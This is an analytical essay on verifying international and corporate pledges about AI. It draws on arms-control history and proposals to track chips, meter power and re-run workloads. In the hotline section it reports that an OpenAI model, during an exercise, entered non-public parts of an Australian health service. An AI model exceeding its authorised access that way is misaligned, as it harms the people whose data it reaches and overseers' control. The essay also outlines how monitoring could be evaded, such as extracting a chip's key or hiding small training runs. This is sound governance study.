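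An *autonomous weapon* selects and attacks targets without a person deciding on each one. A drone that does this may have the same camera, motor and processor as one that a pilot steers by radio. Some piloted drones also use software to follow a moving vehicle, or to finish an attack after jamming has cut the pilot's link, so finding such software in the wreckage does not show whether a person chose the target. An observer who detects no radio control signal cannot conclude that the drone was autonomous either, because a pilot may have steered it through a fibre-optic cable or picked the target before take-off. The best evidence of how the target was chosen is in the attacker's own records.

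Those records might not settle the matter either. An officer who approves 200 targets an hour from a software-generated list spends 18 seconds on each, yet the government could truthfully say that a human was involved in every strike.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a 1980 treaty on inhumane weapons. A group of experts was due to present elements of a possible agreement in 2026. The talks require consensus, so any of the main military powers can block a binding rule. A ban on owning such weapons would be almost as hard to check as a ban on using them, because a software update can quickly turn a piloted drone into an autonomous one.

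### Amodei's ladder

These promises concern what armies do with AI, and leave each country free to build more capable models as fast as it can. In his September essay, Dario Amodei also proposed agreements with authoritarian governments that would limit development. The Associated Press lists them in his order, from the most feasible to the least:

1. a ban on "certain narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI", such as producing biological weapons or letting users do so
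2. tests of new models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, for risks such as cyberattacks
3. a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement
4. a substantial limit on the overall rate of AI development, or even a pause

Events so far fit this ranking. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent expected the two countries to share methods for testing models. But sharing methods does not oblige anyone to test. Trump said afterwards that he and Xi favoured "minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said he would not allow strong regulation aimed at controlling AI, which makes a speed limit or a pause seem unlikely.

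Amodei argues that a limit on how fast AI models improve one another would take little strategic advantage from each side, and he compares it to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. Those treaties became possible only once satellites could count missile silos, and satellites cannot measure how fast AI models improve. A country that secretly ignored the limit could also pull further ahead every month, so the disadvantage to a country that complied may not stay small.

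Amodei called a halt infeasible and undesirable in his November essay, but a week later he said he would support a pause if it were global and verifiable and included China, according to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026). The two positions are compatible if he thinks nobody can meet the condition yet. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Associated Press that the necessary coordination between companies and governments was "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world.

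### Counting chips and checking their work

Most proposals for verifying an AI agreement start with chips, which are harder to hide than ideas or files. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips for months, and only a few factories make them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how one government might find out where another's chips are and what they are being used for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) organises similar methods into six "layers" of checks.

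Inspectors could locate chips by visiting data centres, counting the chips there and installing cameras to check that none are removed. They could also verify a chip's rough location remotely by timing its reply to a signal from a server whose position both sides know. A signal in a fibre-optic cable covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most about 1,000 kilometres of cable away. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, but if someone extracts the key, another machine can answer in the chip's place.

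Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, because developers can increasingly split one training run across several small sites, and a hidden site may be hard to find. Tracking chips works best when one country's companies supply everyone else. AsiaOne reports that China has ordered few of the Nvidia chips it may buy under licence and is trying to produce its own, though Bessent thought China was many years behind. China would need to admit inspectors to its factories for its own chips to be tracked from the start.

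A country would then declare what its chips had been doing, and the other side would check the declaration, for example by re-running random samples of the declared work and comparing the results. Power meters could show whether the declared work accounts for all the electricity the chips used. The other side could also use *network taps*, which are devices on the cables between chips, to look for data that does not fit the declaration. Security features inside the chips could record which programs they ran.

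| Method | What it can show | How ready it is | What it may expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to data centres | How many chips a site has, and whether they stay there | Could begin at once | The site's layout and computing power |
| Location signals | Roughly where each chip is | Needs chips that resist tampering | Little beyond the location |
| Security features in chips | Which programs and models ran | Has unsolved technical problems, and some chips may need replacing | Models and code, if the records leak |
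| Network taps | Whether traffic between chips fits the declared work | Could be added to existing chips, but the strongest versions need new hardware | Models and data in transit |
| Power meters and re-run samples | Whether the declared work is real and complete | Needs computers that both sides trust | The code and data in the samples |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any breach that staff know about | Could begin soon | Whatever else the staff know |
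| National intelligence | Potentially any breach | Already in use | Secrets unrelated to the agreement |

The methods that reveal the most about what a chip is doing are the least ready for use. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical methods until research makes substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart say most of the methods they describe need years of development, but argue that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. They are right, but physical access is usually what rivals are least willing to give.

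To keep re-run samples confidential, the two sides could build a small data centre that both had inspected and neither could secretly alter. It would repeat the calculations and report only whether the results matched. The sensor at the Soviet missile factory followed the same principle, but a data centre is far more complicated than a factory gate, so a hidden flaw would be much harder to rule out.

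Each side also has to trust the equipment. A Chinese company that installed a monitoring chip from an American supplier might reasonably suspect that the chip does more than monitor. In 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and remote shutdown features in its chips. Network taps have an advantage because the two governments could examine the design together and add the taps to existing hardware.

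Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification: chip features, network taps, power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. If each had a 30 per cent chance of revealing a breach and all six were fully independent, the chance that at least one would reveal it would be 88 per cent. But a government that can frighten its engineers can make both interviews and whistleblower programmes useless, which would reduce the chance to 76 per cent. That would still be high by the standards of the small model, but nobody has tested whether the real chances are anywhere near 30 per cent.

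Another proposal is that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate with inspectors as a breach in itself. Other governments would then not have to guess why a country had refused, as they did with Iraq. But the rule would punish an honest country for protecting an unrelated secret, so governments might insist on exceptions that a cheater could also use.

### Why training is easier to monitor than use

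A large training run is hard to hide because it takes up a noticeable share of a country's computing power. Suppose a country has 100,000 declared AI chips that run all year, for a total of 876 million chip-hours. A secret training run on 10,000 of them for 100 days would take 24 million chip-hours, or 2.7 per cent of the total. Inspectors could rule out such a run if they accounted for 98 per cent of the chip-hours, but not if they accounted for only 95 per cent.

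A trained model may need very little computing power to do a forbidden task. A job that runs on eight chips for an hour uses one three-millionth as much computing as that training run, so this kind of accounting would not detect it.

Re-running samples has the same weakness. Suppose the country divides its declared work into 10,000 equal pieces and uses 270 of them to hide the secret training run. If a re-run always exposes a false piece, checking 100 pieces at random has about a 94 per cent chance of detecting the training run. If a forbidden job is hidden behind only one piece, the chance is 1 per cent.

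Baker and colleagues therefore limit their proposals to activities that use thousands of chips for several months. They also want to avoid intruding on smaller projects. Their methods could cover releasing a model to millions of people, which also takes many chips, but not a military unit asking a model for help with one operation.

One of Scher and Thiergart's most promising ideas depends on leaving the use of models unrestricted. During training, chips must constantly exchange updates to the numbers that make up the model. For a model with a trillion such numbers, one complete update can take up about two terabytes, whereas a 500-word answer takes up about three kilobytes. Inspectors could therefore divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The chips could still run models that answer questions, but could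 not efficiently train a large model together. This would help to enforce a ban on large training runs, though engineers keep finding ways to train with less communication. It would not stop a forbidden use of an existing model.

To monitor use, inspectors would have to know about every copy of the model. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the model's weights inside one heavily guarded data centre and watching that site closely. This cannot work for open-weight models, which are already on private computers all over the world.

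Inspectors at such a site could re-run some of the model's answers to check that the declared model had produced them. Two runs of the same model may differ slightly, because chips round numbers and so the result depends on the order of the calculations. Inspectors therefore have to distinguish differences caused by rounding from those caused by a different model, and Baker and colleagues discuss ways to do this. But even a perfect match shows only which model produced an answer, not the purpose of the request. A vaccine laboratory and a weapons programme might both ask how to make a virus easier to grow.

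Scher and Thiergart also consider training models to refuse to help anyone break an international agreement. They think a few years of research would probably make this feasible for models like those of 2024, but that it may be extremely difficult for much more capable ones. A rival would also need proof that the other government had not kept a copy of the model without this training.

By 2026 the most pressing concern was the use of AI to do AI research. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to prepare to slow automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, an American think tank. IFP recommends that the United States use its AI talks with China to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways to verify compliance. It also wants national AI institutes to build the technical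 capacity for this verification. An agent that helps design a better model runs on the same chips as one that answers customers, so someone who measures only electricity or traffic may not be able to tell them apart.

### What a rival could check

Ranked by how well a rival could check them, Amodei's four agreements come out in a different order.

Tests before release would be the easiest to check for models that reach the public, because a rival can run the same tests once a model is on sale and compare the results. For unreleased models, Scher and Thiergart describe *trusted execution environments*, secure areas of a chip that run only code both sides have approved. These could show that the model a government tested is the one it uses, without revealing the model. But existing chips may not be secure enough to resist a determined government, and a country could leave its military models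 out of the arrangement.

A pause on large training runs alone would be the next easiest to check, because the chip-based methods are suited to detecting such runs. A pause in all progress would be much harder to check, because researchers can improve training methods with relatively few chips. Each improvement also reduces the number of chips a forbidden run needs. If that number halved every year, a run that now takes 10,000 chips for 100 days would take only 2,500 chips for the same time after two years, so any limit on computing power would have to keep falling.

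The speed limit on recursive self-improvement is even harder to verify, because it depends on how people use finished models. Even if the two governments defined it as a cap on computing power for AI research, as Lifland suggests for companies, inspectors would have to decide which of millions of computing jobs counted as research. Embedded evaluators could help, but China and the United States would each have to admit people the other trusted.

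A ban on narrow dangerous uses is the hardest to check when the user is a government. A few scientists with a model on their own computers could work on a biological weapon, and the work would look much like medical research. The part of the ban that covers public models is easier to check, because anyone can ask one for help with a weapon and see whether it refuses.

The ban on dangerous uses of AI is the easiest agreement to reach, and it may also need the least verification. Nixon gave up germ weapons partly because they added little for a country that already had nuclear weapons, and neither Washington nor Beijing wants terrorists to have germ weapons. The Soviet germ weapons programme shows that a government can still be tempted, but the ban could survive weak verification.

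The speed limit has no such protection, because breaking it could bring a large advantage and the checks are weak. Amodei is probably right that governments would accept it sooner than a pause in large training runs, but a pause would be more credible once agreed. Cheating on a pause would bring a larger advantage, though, because a rival that had stopped would need time to restart. A pause would therefore need the higher chance of detection that chip monitoring might provide.

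### The hotline of September 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in September 2026 to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Bessent had proposed the channel to Chinese officials in Manhattan a few days earlier, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The American and Chinese announcements are almost identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on communication between their armed forces in a crisis (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*).

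The channel is meant to let either government quickly warn the other of a serious incident involving its models. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would count. This was still unclear in mid-November, when EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) also found no public information about who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

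A hotline can still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. EconoTimes reports that in June 2026, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. If a model did the same to a Chinese hospital, Beijing might take it for an American attack. With a prompt call, Washington could explain what had happened before anyone retaliated. EconoTimes cites an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* by Christopher LaRoche, who warns that the United States and China have no shared criteria for when to call or how to respond.

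In the small model, a working hotline would lower *q*, the chance that a false alarm ends an honest pact. It would do little to raise *p*, the chance of catching a cheater, because each government decides what to report. Silence could mean that nothing had happened, that the government was hiding something, or that the company responsible had not told it. A government caught hacking could also use the hotline to call the attack an accident. The hotline in the 2015 agreement on trade secrets had the same limits.

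An alert that came with the model's activity records would be more convincing, but the records might reveal how the model works or what its developers were testing. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited by EconoTimes, thinks the two countries could begin by exchanging limited, nonsensitive technical information. Bessent wanted the talks to cover human control and testing before release, but China's public summary listed neither.

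The talks have also left out a possible bargain over chips. Baker and colleagues write that if the United States could verify how other countries used its chips, it might replace broad export bans with narrower rules. That would give China a reason to accept monitoring. But the Americans kept export controls out of the September talks on the alert system, and they tightened the controls three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

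## What the pledges that held have in common

Most promises about AI are too recent to have a record, so the evidence on what makes a no-use pledge last comes mainly from older cases. Chemical weapons and nuclear tests each have two rows in the table because open and hidden use had very different results.

| Promise | Can rivals detect a breach? | Can they attribute it? | Temptation | Punishment | Result |
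|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gas in battle (1925, 1993) | Usually within hours | Usually, though proof may take years | High against an enemy who can't reply | At first gas in return, later sanctions and some air strikes | Held between equals, failed against weaker enemies |
| No poisoning with chemical agents (1993) | Only if someone tests for the agent | Often, if the agent is rare | High for a government that fears an opponent | Expulsions and sanctions | Russia very probably broke it several times |
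| No germ weapons (1972) | Hardly at all from outside | Yes, with testimony from insiders | High for the Soviet Union | Private pressure, after 1989 | The Soviet Union broke it from the start |
| No open-air nuclear tests (1963) | Yes, from abroad | Yes | Modest, since underground tests stayed legal | None needed | Held among the three founders |
| No nuclear tests at all (1996) | Above about half a kiloton, less reliably if muffled | Usually, from the location | Modest | Accusations | No declared test since 2017, some alleged secret ones |
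| No hacking for trade secrets (2015) | Often, but late | The group often, the purpose seldom | High | Indictments and threatened sanctions | Fewer break-ins, then new accusations |
| No social bots (Germany, 2017) | Poorly, with many false alarms | Hardly | Low | Embarrassment | Apparently kept |
| Labels on AI campaign images (2024–25) | Yes, but after the vote | Easily, on a party's own account | Mostly low | None | Often ignored |
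| No covert persuasion by AI (few explicit promises) | Seldom | Only with internal records | Low, except in close contests | Closed accounts | Unknown |
| A 14-day wait before a new model does AI research (2026) | Only from inside | Trivially | Low, unless the model is a big advance | None specified | Too early to tell |
| Limits on AI between states | Large training runs yes, most uses no | Depends on access | From low to very high | None agreed | Too early to tell |

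Where a pledge clearly held, either the other side would have noticed a breach or a breach would have gained little. Both were true of the 1963 ban on open-air nuclear tests. The ban on germ weapons failed worst, and the Soviet Union had a strong temptation to break it and little risk of being detected.

The labelling promises are the exception. Parties broke them even though the temptation was small and anyone could see whose account had posted the image, because a small temptation is enough when a party expects no penalty.

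### When forbidden use looks like permitted use

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) tries to explain why governments manage to limit some weapons and not others. It looks at two features of the technology. *Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell its military use from its civilian use. *Integration* is how widely armies and industries use it for other things. If the two uses look alike, inspectors need closer access. If the technology is also widely used, that access will show them a lot that is unrelated to the agreement, so the host has more reason to keep them out.

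Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies. Some of these changed category over time, which gave them 29 episodes to study.

| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since 1970: treaties met few technical obstacles | Warships, aircraft, tanks: treaties with restricted inspections or none |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear fuel, chemical weapons: narrow treaties or intrusive inspections | Hacking tools, drones, modern biotechnology: hardly any treaties |

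They call the last combination the "dead zone".

Missiles became easier to control once they looked different from space rockets. American satellites had found the main Soviet space launch sites by 1962, but the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launching facilities as the missile force. The United States therefore demanded extensive inspections during the 1964 talks on a missile freeze, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still launched from well-known pads. Coe and Vaynman credit satellites with making the later treaties possible, whereas Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to the change in the rockets. Both explanations can be right, because satellites could count silos only after the silos were built.

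Spacecraft changed in the opposite direction. One that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. The United States and the Soviet Union held three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, starting in 1978, but failed to reach an agreement. The Soviet Union repeatedly asked for the ban to include the American Space Shuttle. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that a complete ban would be impossible to verify and that inspections might reveal too much.

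Chemical weapons fit the scheme fairly well. Armies have few other uses for the chemicals, so inspections reveal little about the rest of the army. But the chemical industry is widespread, and it pressed for limits on inspections to protect its trade secrets. Vaynman and Volpe point out that the Geneva Protocol had avoided this problem by covering only battlefield use, which is the easiest to observe.

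The Biological Weapons Convention is harder to reconcile with Vaynman and Volpe's theory, because it is a treaty in an area where the theory predicts treaties will fail. They count it as support because it has severe verification problems. It does have these problems, but if a missing treaty and an unverifiable one both confirm the theory, only a well-verified one could refute it.

The scheme also classifies technologies, but a no-use pledge restricts what states do with them. A reactor that makes bomb fuel looks like one that makes electricity, but a large nuclear explosion is easy to recognize, so a test ban is easier to check than you would expect from the technology alone. The 2015 hacking promise is harder to check than a ban on all break-ins would be, because it allows the same break-in for a different purpose.

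Vaynman and Volpe's scheme includes only weapons and the platforms that carry them. They exclude code-breaking, and bots, campaign images and persuasive chatbots also fall outside the scheme. But their two questions are still useful if adapted to ask whether a forbidden use resembles a permitted one, and what else an inspector would learn. A bot resembles an enthusiastic supporter, and an inspector searching a party's computers for bots would also find its campaign strategy.

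Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to end up in the dead zone. They suggest that governments limit behaviour instead of capabilities and watch for the effects, even though governments could then respond only after the damage was done. Watching for effects may work for an attack on a power grid, but a rival may never see the effects of a slanted chatbot or a model that helps to build its successor.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies their theory and also concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. It makes an exception for superintelligence, arguing that arms control could work there without an ideal balance between transparency and security. It also argues that a race to build superintelligence would be self-defeating. Governments that believed this would be less tempted to cheat, so weaker checks might be enough. A government that expected to win the race safely would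 require much stronger checks.

### Watching something else instead

Rivals who can't observe a forbidden act may still be able to monitor something it requires. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have to declare their weapons factories. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), they have declared 97, and inspectors have confirmed that most were destroyed. The paper proposes treating AI chips similarly, starting by concentrating them in monitored data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also draws a strong analogy between controlling chips and controlling the ingredients of chemical weapons, but warns that the nuclear inspection system took decades to build and still has significant gaps.

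This method works only if a cheater needs a lot of the ingredient. Syria's air force needed only chlorine, and AI researchers may need only a few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an investigation of the technical innovations used in two language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these innovations with less computing capacity than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips to test which of its ideas work at scale.

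Rivals can also limit the promise to what they can detect, as the 1963 test ban did. The drawback is that the competition moves to whatever the promise leaves out, which in that case was underground testing.

Outsiders can work inside the organisation that made the promise. AI companies have only begun to try this, but Scher points out that the American nuclear regulator has stationed full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978. Those inspectors work for an agency with legal powers, whereas evaluators still need an AI company's invitation.

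Biopreparat shows how much an insider can reveal, and how long rivals may have to wait for one. Scher suggests paying whistleblowers and offering them and their families asylum. The American financial regulator gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. At those rates, a €15 million fine for an unlabelled deepfake would earn an informant between €1.5 million and €4.5 million. Such sums might attract false accusations, so someone would have to check the claims. Scher also suggests requiring at least five employees from different divisions to regularly sign a statement that no forbidden research is under way. A company that wanted to cheat would have to deceive them or persuade them to lie.

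Better defences, such as post-quantum encryption, reduce the gain from cheating without the rival's cooperation.

The most thorough substitute is to give up the capability itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires this, though Syria hid part of its stockpile. A government that does so can no longer reply in kind. Some capabilities are also very hard to give up convincingly. A government can burn its poison gas in front of inspectors, but if it deletes an AI model, they can't be sure it has deleted every copy.

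### Five ways for a pledge to end

The Soviet germ weapons programme is the classic case of secret cheating. The Hudson Institute's *Arms Control the Lesson of Russia's Serial Treaty Violations* argues that Russia had good reason to violate the 1987 missile treaty secretly instead of withdrawing from it, because the United States would keep complying as long as the treaty stood. Secret cheating also does better than an open break in the small model. With the model's first set of numbers and a 10 per cent chance of detection per round, a side that cheats until its rival catches it earns about 31 on average, compared with 30 for honesty. A side that openly breaks the pact earns only 14, even if its rival needs a full round to react.

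Yet some pledges end openly. The Soviet Union could not have hidden its 1961 nuclear tests, and a company that rewrites its published safety policy may do so because it has too many employees to break the policy secretly. A long notice period would at least give the other side time to prepare.

A pledge can also collapse because one side wrongly suspects the other of breaking it. Some Soviet officials apparently believed that the United States still had germ weapons. If the 2020 tremor at Lop Nur was an earthquake, a false suspicion has helped weaken the ban on nuclear tests. More alarms make this problem worse unless the accused can answer them.

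Proxies let a side benefit from a breach without committing it. Supporters' bots can help a party that has kept its word, and contractors may steal for a government that does not "knowingly" support them. A pledge would be stronger if it obliged each side to stop such helpers once they were reported, although a rival could then report helpers who don't exist.

Finally, a competitor that never signed can undermine a pledge for those that did. Other German parties promised to label AI images even though the AfD did not join them, so they were restraining themselves while a major rival was not. Anthropic cited less careful competitors as its reason for dropping its commitment to pause training unilaterally.

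### The case that rivals will cheat

Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that the United States wants to preserve the existing world order while China and Russia want to overturn it, and that no treaty can reconcile these aims. American officials hoped that the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences would remove the Soviet Union's reason to build more missiles, but the Soviet Union then carried out its largest build-up of missiles able to strike American forces. Trachtenberg cites the strategist Colin Gray, who often said that arms control works best when it is needed least. For example, the United States could easily reach an agreement with Britain but does not need one.

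Sceptics can also point to the naval limits of the 1930s. Warships are about as easy to observe as any weapon, yet Italy, Japan and the Soviet Union all bent or broke the limits, according to the Hoover Institution. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, concludes that arms control will almost inevitably keep producing agreements that disadvantage the United States unless the government appoints a special team to guard against wishful thinking.

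The Soviet germ weapons programme fits this argument, but few governments have had more opposed aims than Britain and Nazi Germany, and neither used gas against the other's army on any significant scale. Opposed aims give a rival a reason to look for an advantage, but cheating doesn't always bring one. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, add that the superpowers negotiated the 1987 missile treaty during a tense period. In their view, each state needs to believe that the other benefits from an agreement, but they don't need to trust each other.

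Gray's remark is partly right about no-use pledges, since some pledges that lasted forbade things of little value. But it is wrong about gas in 1944, when both sides had large stocks and much to fear from each other's.

### The case for better verification

People who design verification systems reply that the checks don't have to be perfect. Several weak checks together can make cheating too risky, because a government determined to cheat has to defeat them all. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks on large-scale AI and outline a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, though many of the devices don't exist yet. Scher expects that making certain AI research a crime would by itself cut effort on that research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level. He calls this figure speculative, and it would not apply to a government that ordered its own scientists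 to break the law.

Past treaties relied on physical measurements that experts on both sides could check against objective standards. Researchers are trying to work out what a model is doing from its internal calculations, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that no method yet gives conclusive evidence that experts would generally accept. Counting chips avoids this problem, which is one reason treaty designers prefer it, but it doesn't show what a model is for.

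The designers' best evidence comes from nuclear inspections. In *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, Peh and Park (2026) argue that inspectors did their job in North Korea by exposing violations, which made United Nations action and a 1994 agreement with the United States possible. North Korea still left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and built nuclear weapons. Peh and Park count detection itself as a success because inspectors have no power of enforcement. That is fair to the inspectors, but a rival deciding whether to believe a promise also needs to know what would happen after inspectors reported a breach.

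Some agreements settle that question in advance. Egel and Vaynman give the example of the Iran nuclear deal, under which other members could restore sanctions without leaving the deal, and Iran could have them lifted by returning to compliance. Such a penalty is easier to threaten credibly than the collapse of the whole pact, because the injured side can impose it without giving up the agreement's benefits. None of the AI companies' promises includes a similar provision.

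### The case for stigma

Scholars of norms think both of these arguments start too late, because they assume a government is already calculating whether to cheat. Leaders who regard poison gas as something only barbarians use may never consider whether cheating would benefit them. Such restraint would be especially valuable for promises that nobody can check, because it doesn't depend on the threat of being caught.

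Duck of Minerva's *Taboo or Not Taboo* (2013) argues that a norm can survive violations, depending on how the violator justifies them and how others respond. Governments mostly ignored Iraq's gas attacks in the 1980s, but Syria's in 2013 caused an outcry, and Syria then joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Price's *Syria and the Chemical Weapons Taboo* (2019) concludes that the attacks in Syria had not eroded the taboo overall. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Erosion of the Norm of Using Chemical Weapons* (2025) disagrees, citing assassinations by Russia and North Korea as well as the war in Syria.

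After a sarin attack in Syria, Good Authority, a political science site, predicted that the violations there were unlikely to lead to routine use of chemical weapons in future conflicts. Russian troops have since used tear gas routinely in Ukraine, if Ukraine's figures are even roughly right. The prediction has held better for deadlier agents, so the taboo may now protect soldiers from sarin but not from tear gas.

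Governments that break the norm usually still claim to support it. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2022) notes that Vladimir Putin publicly supported the ban on chemical weapons while Russian leaders denied poisoning Alexei Navalny, and that half of Russians doubted that anyone had poisoned him. Such hypocrisy suggests that the stigma still matters. But when use is hard to prove, a government can break the rule and keep much of its reputation for obeying it.

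Morrow (2009) argues in *The Laws of War as an International Institution* that a treaty sets a norm by telling each side what the other expects, and that the norm lasts only if both sides find it in their interest to follow it. States have generally followed the chemical weapons treaties but not the limits on attacking civilians. His earlier article, *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), found that states complied less on issues where individuals had more scope to commit violations. A gas attack usually needs stocks, trained troops and orders, whereas one soldier can shoot a prisoner. Promises about AI look weak by this measure, since a few people with a capable model can do a lot.

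The article also found that democracies that ratified a treaty were more likely to comply with it, while ratification made no difference to how other governments behaved. If the same is true of AI, China's signature would do very little to reassure the United States without some way to check compliance.

For now, stigma is unlikely to limit the use of AI in AI research, because the companies discuss it openly and many of their employees are proud of it. Stigma is more likely to limit covert persuasion, since people already dislike being deceived.

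### Does one violation lead to others?

Egel and Vaynman argue that cheating need not destroy an agreement. The Soviet Union violated both the SALT II treaty and the 1972 limits on missile defences, but neither agreement collapsed at the time, and the superpowers later signed new ones. Syria's gas attacks did not cause many other countries to use gas in war, and North Korea's exit from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty did not start a rush to build nuclear weapons.

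*State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions* (Kaplow, 2014) is less reassuring. Kaplow argues that when each member's restraint depends on the others', members use an agreement's record to predict whether it will hold. Known violations therefore lead to more violations. Data on violations of the nuclear non-proliferation rules strongly supported this. The two findings are compatible, because an agreement can survive for years while its members become more likely to cheat.

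Whether a pledge survives a breach depends largely on how many others each member needs to keep it. Suppose six AI companies each keep a promise as long as at least three of the other five do. If one or two break it, the rest stay in, but a third breach ends the pact. Now suppose one company insists on all five others, the next on four, and so on down to one that needs nobody. If that last company breaks the promise for its own reasons, the most demanding company quits, then the next, until nobody is left.

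Pledges also differ in how much one member's breach hurts the others. Syria's use of chemical weapons did not make them more useful to France, but if an AI company learns that a rival has skipped an agreed waiting period, it may fall further behind each day it keeps waiting. Pledges between AI companies are therefore probably more fragile than the chemical weapons ban.

### The breaches nobody knows about

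All these arguments rely on breaches that became known, often by luck. Pasechnik happened to travel to France, someone carried samples from Navalny's body out of Russia, and the Zurich researchers told Reddit's moderators what they had done. More careful or luckier cheats are missing from the record. Peh and Park mention that inspectors failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programmes before 1991. Until then, Iraq would have counted as a success for the non-proliferation treaty, while North Korea, which the inspectors caught, counts as a failure.

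Suppose rivals make 100 pledges and secretly break 40 of them. If a quarter of the breaches are discovered, 90 pledges will seem to have held, and if only one in 20 is discovered, 98 will. So, other things being equal, the pledges that are hardest to check will appear to have been kept most often.

Even a pledge that held may not have restrained anyone. The German parties probably had little use for bots, and states will almost always comply with a treaty that requires only what they would have done anyway. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom raised this problem in the title of a 1996 article, *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* In 2005 the political scientist Jana von Stein asked whether treaties constrain states or merely screen them, by attracting those that already intended to comply.

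The most informative cases are pledges that held after breaking them became more attractive. Germany did not use its nerve agents against the Allied armies even in 1945, when it was losing the war and had large stocks of gas. Anthropic's 14-day wait will face a comparable test if a competitor is about to overtake the company when it trains a model far better than its last one.
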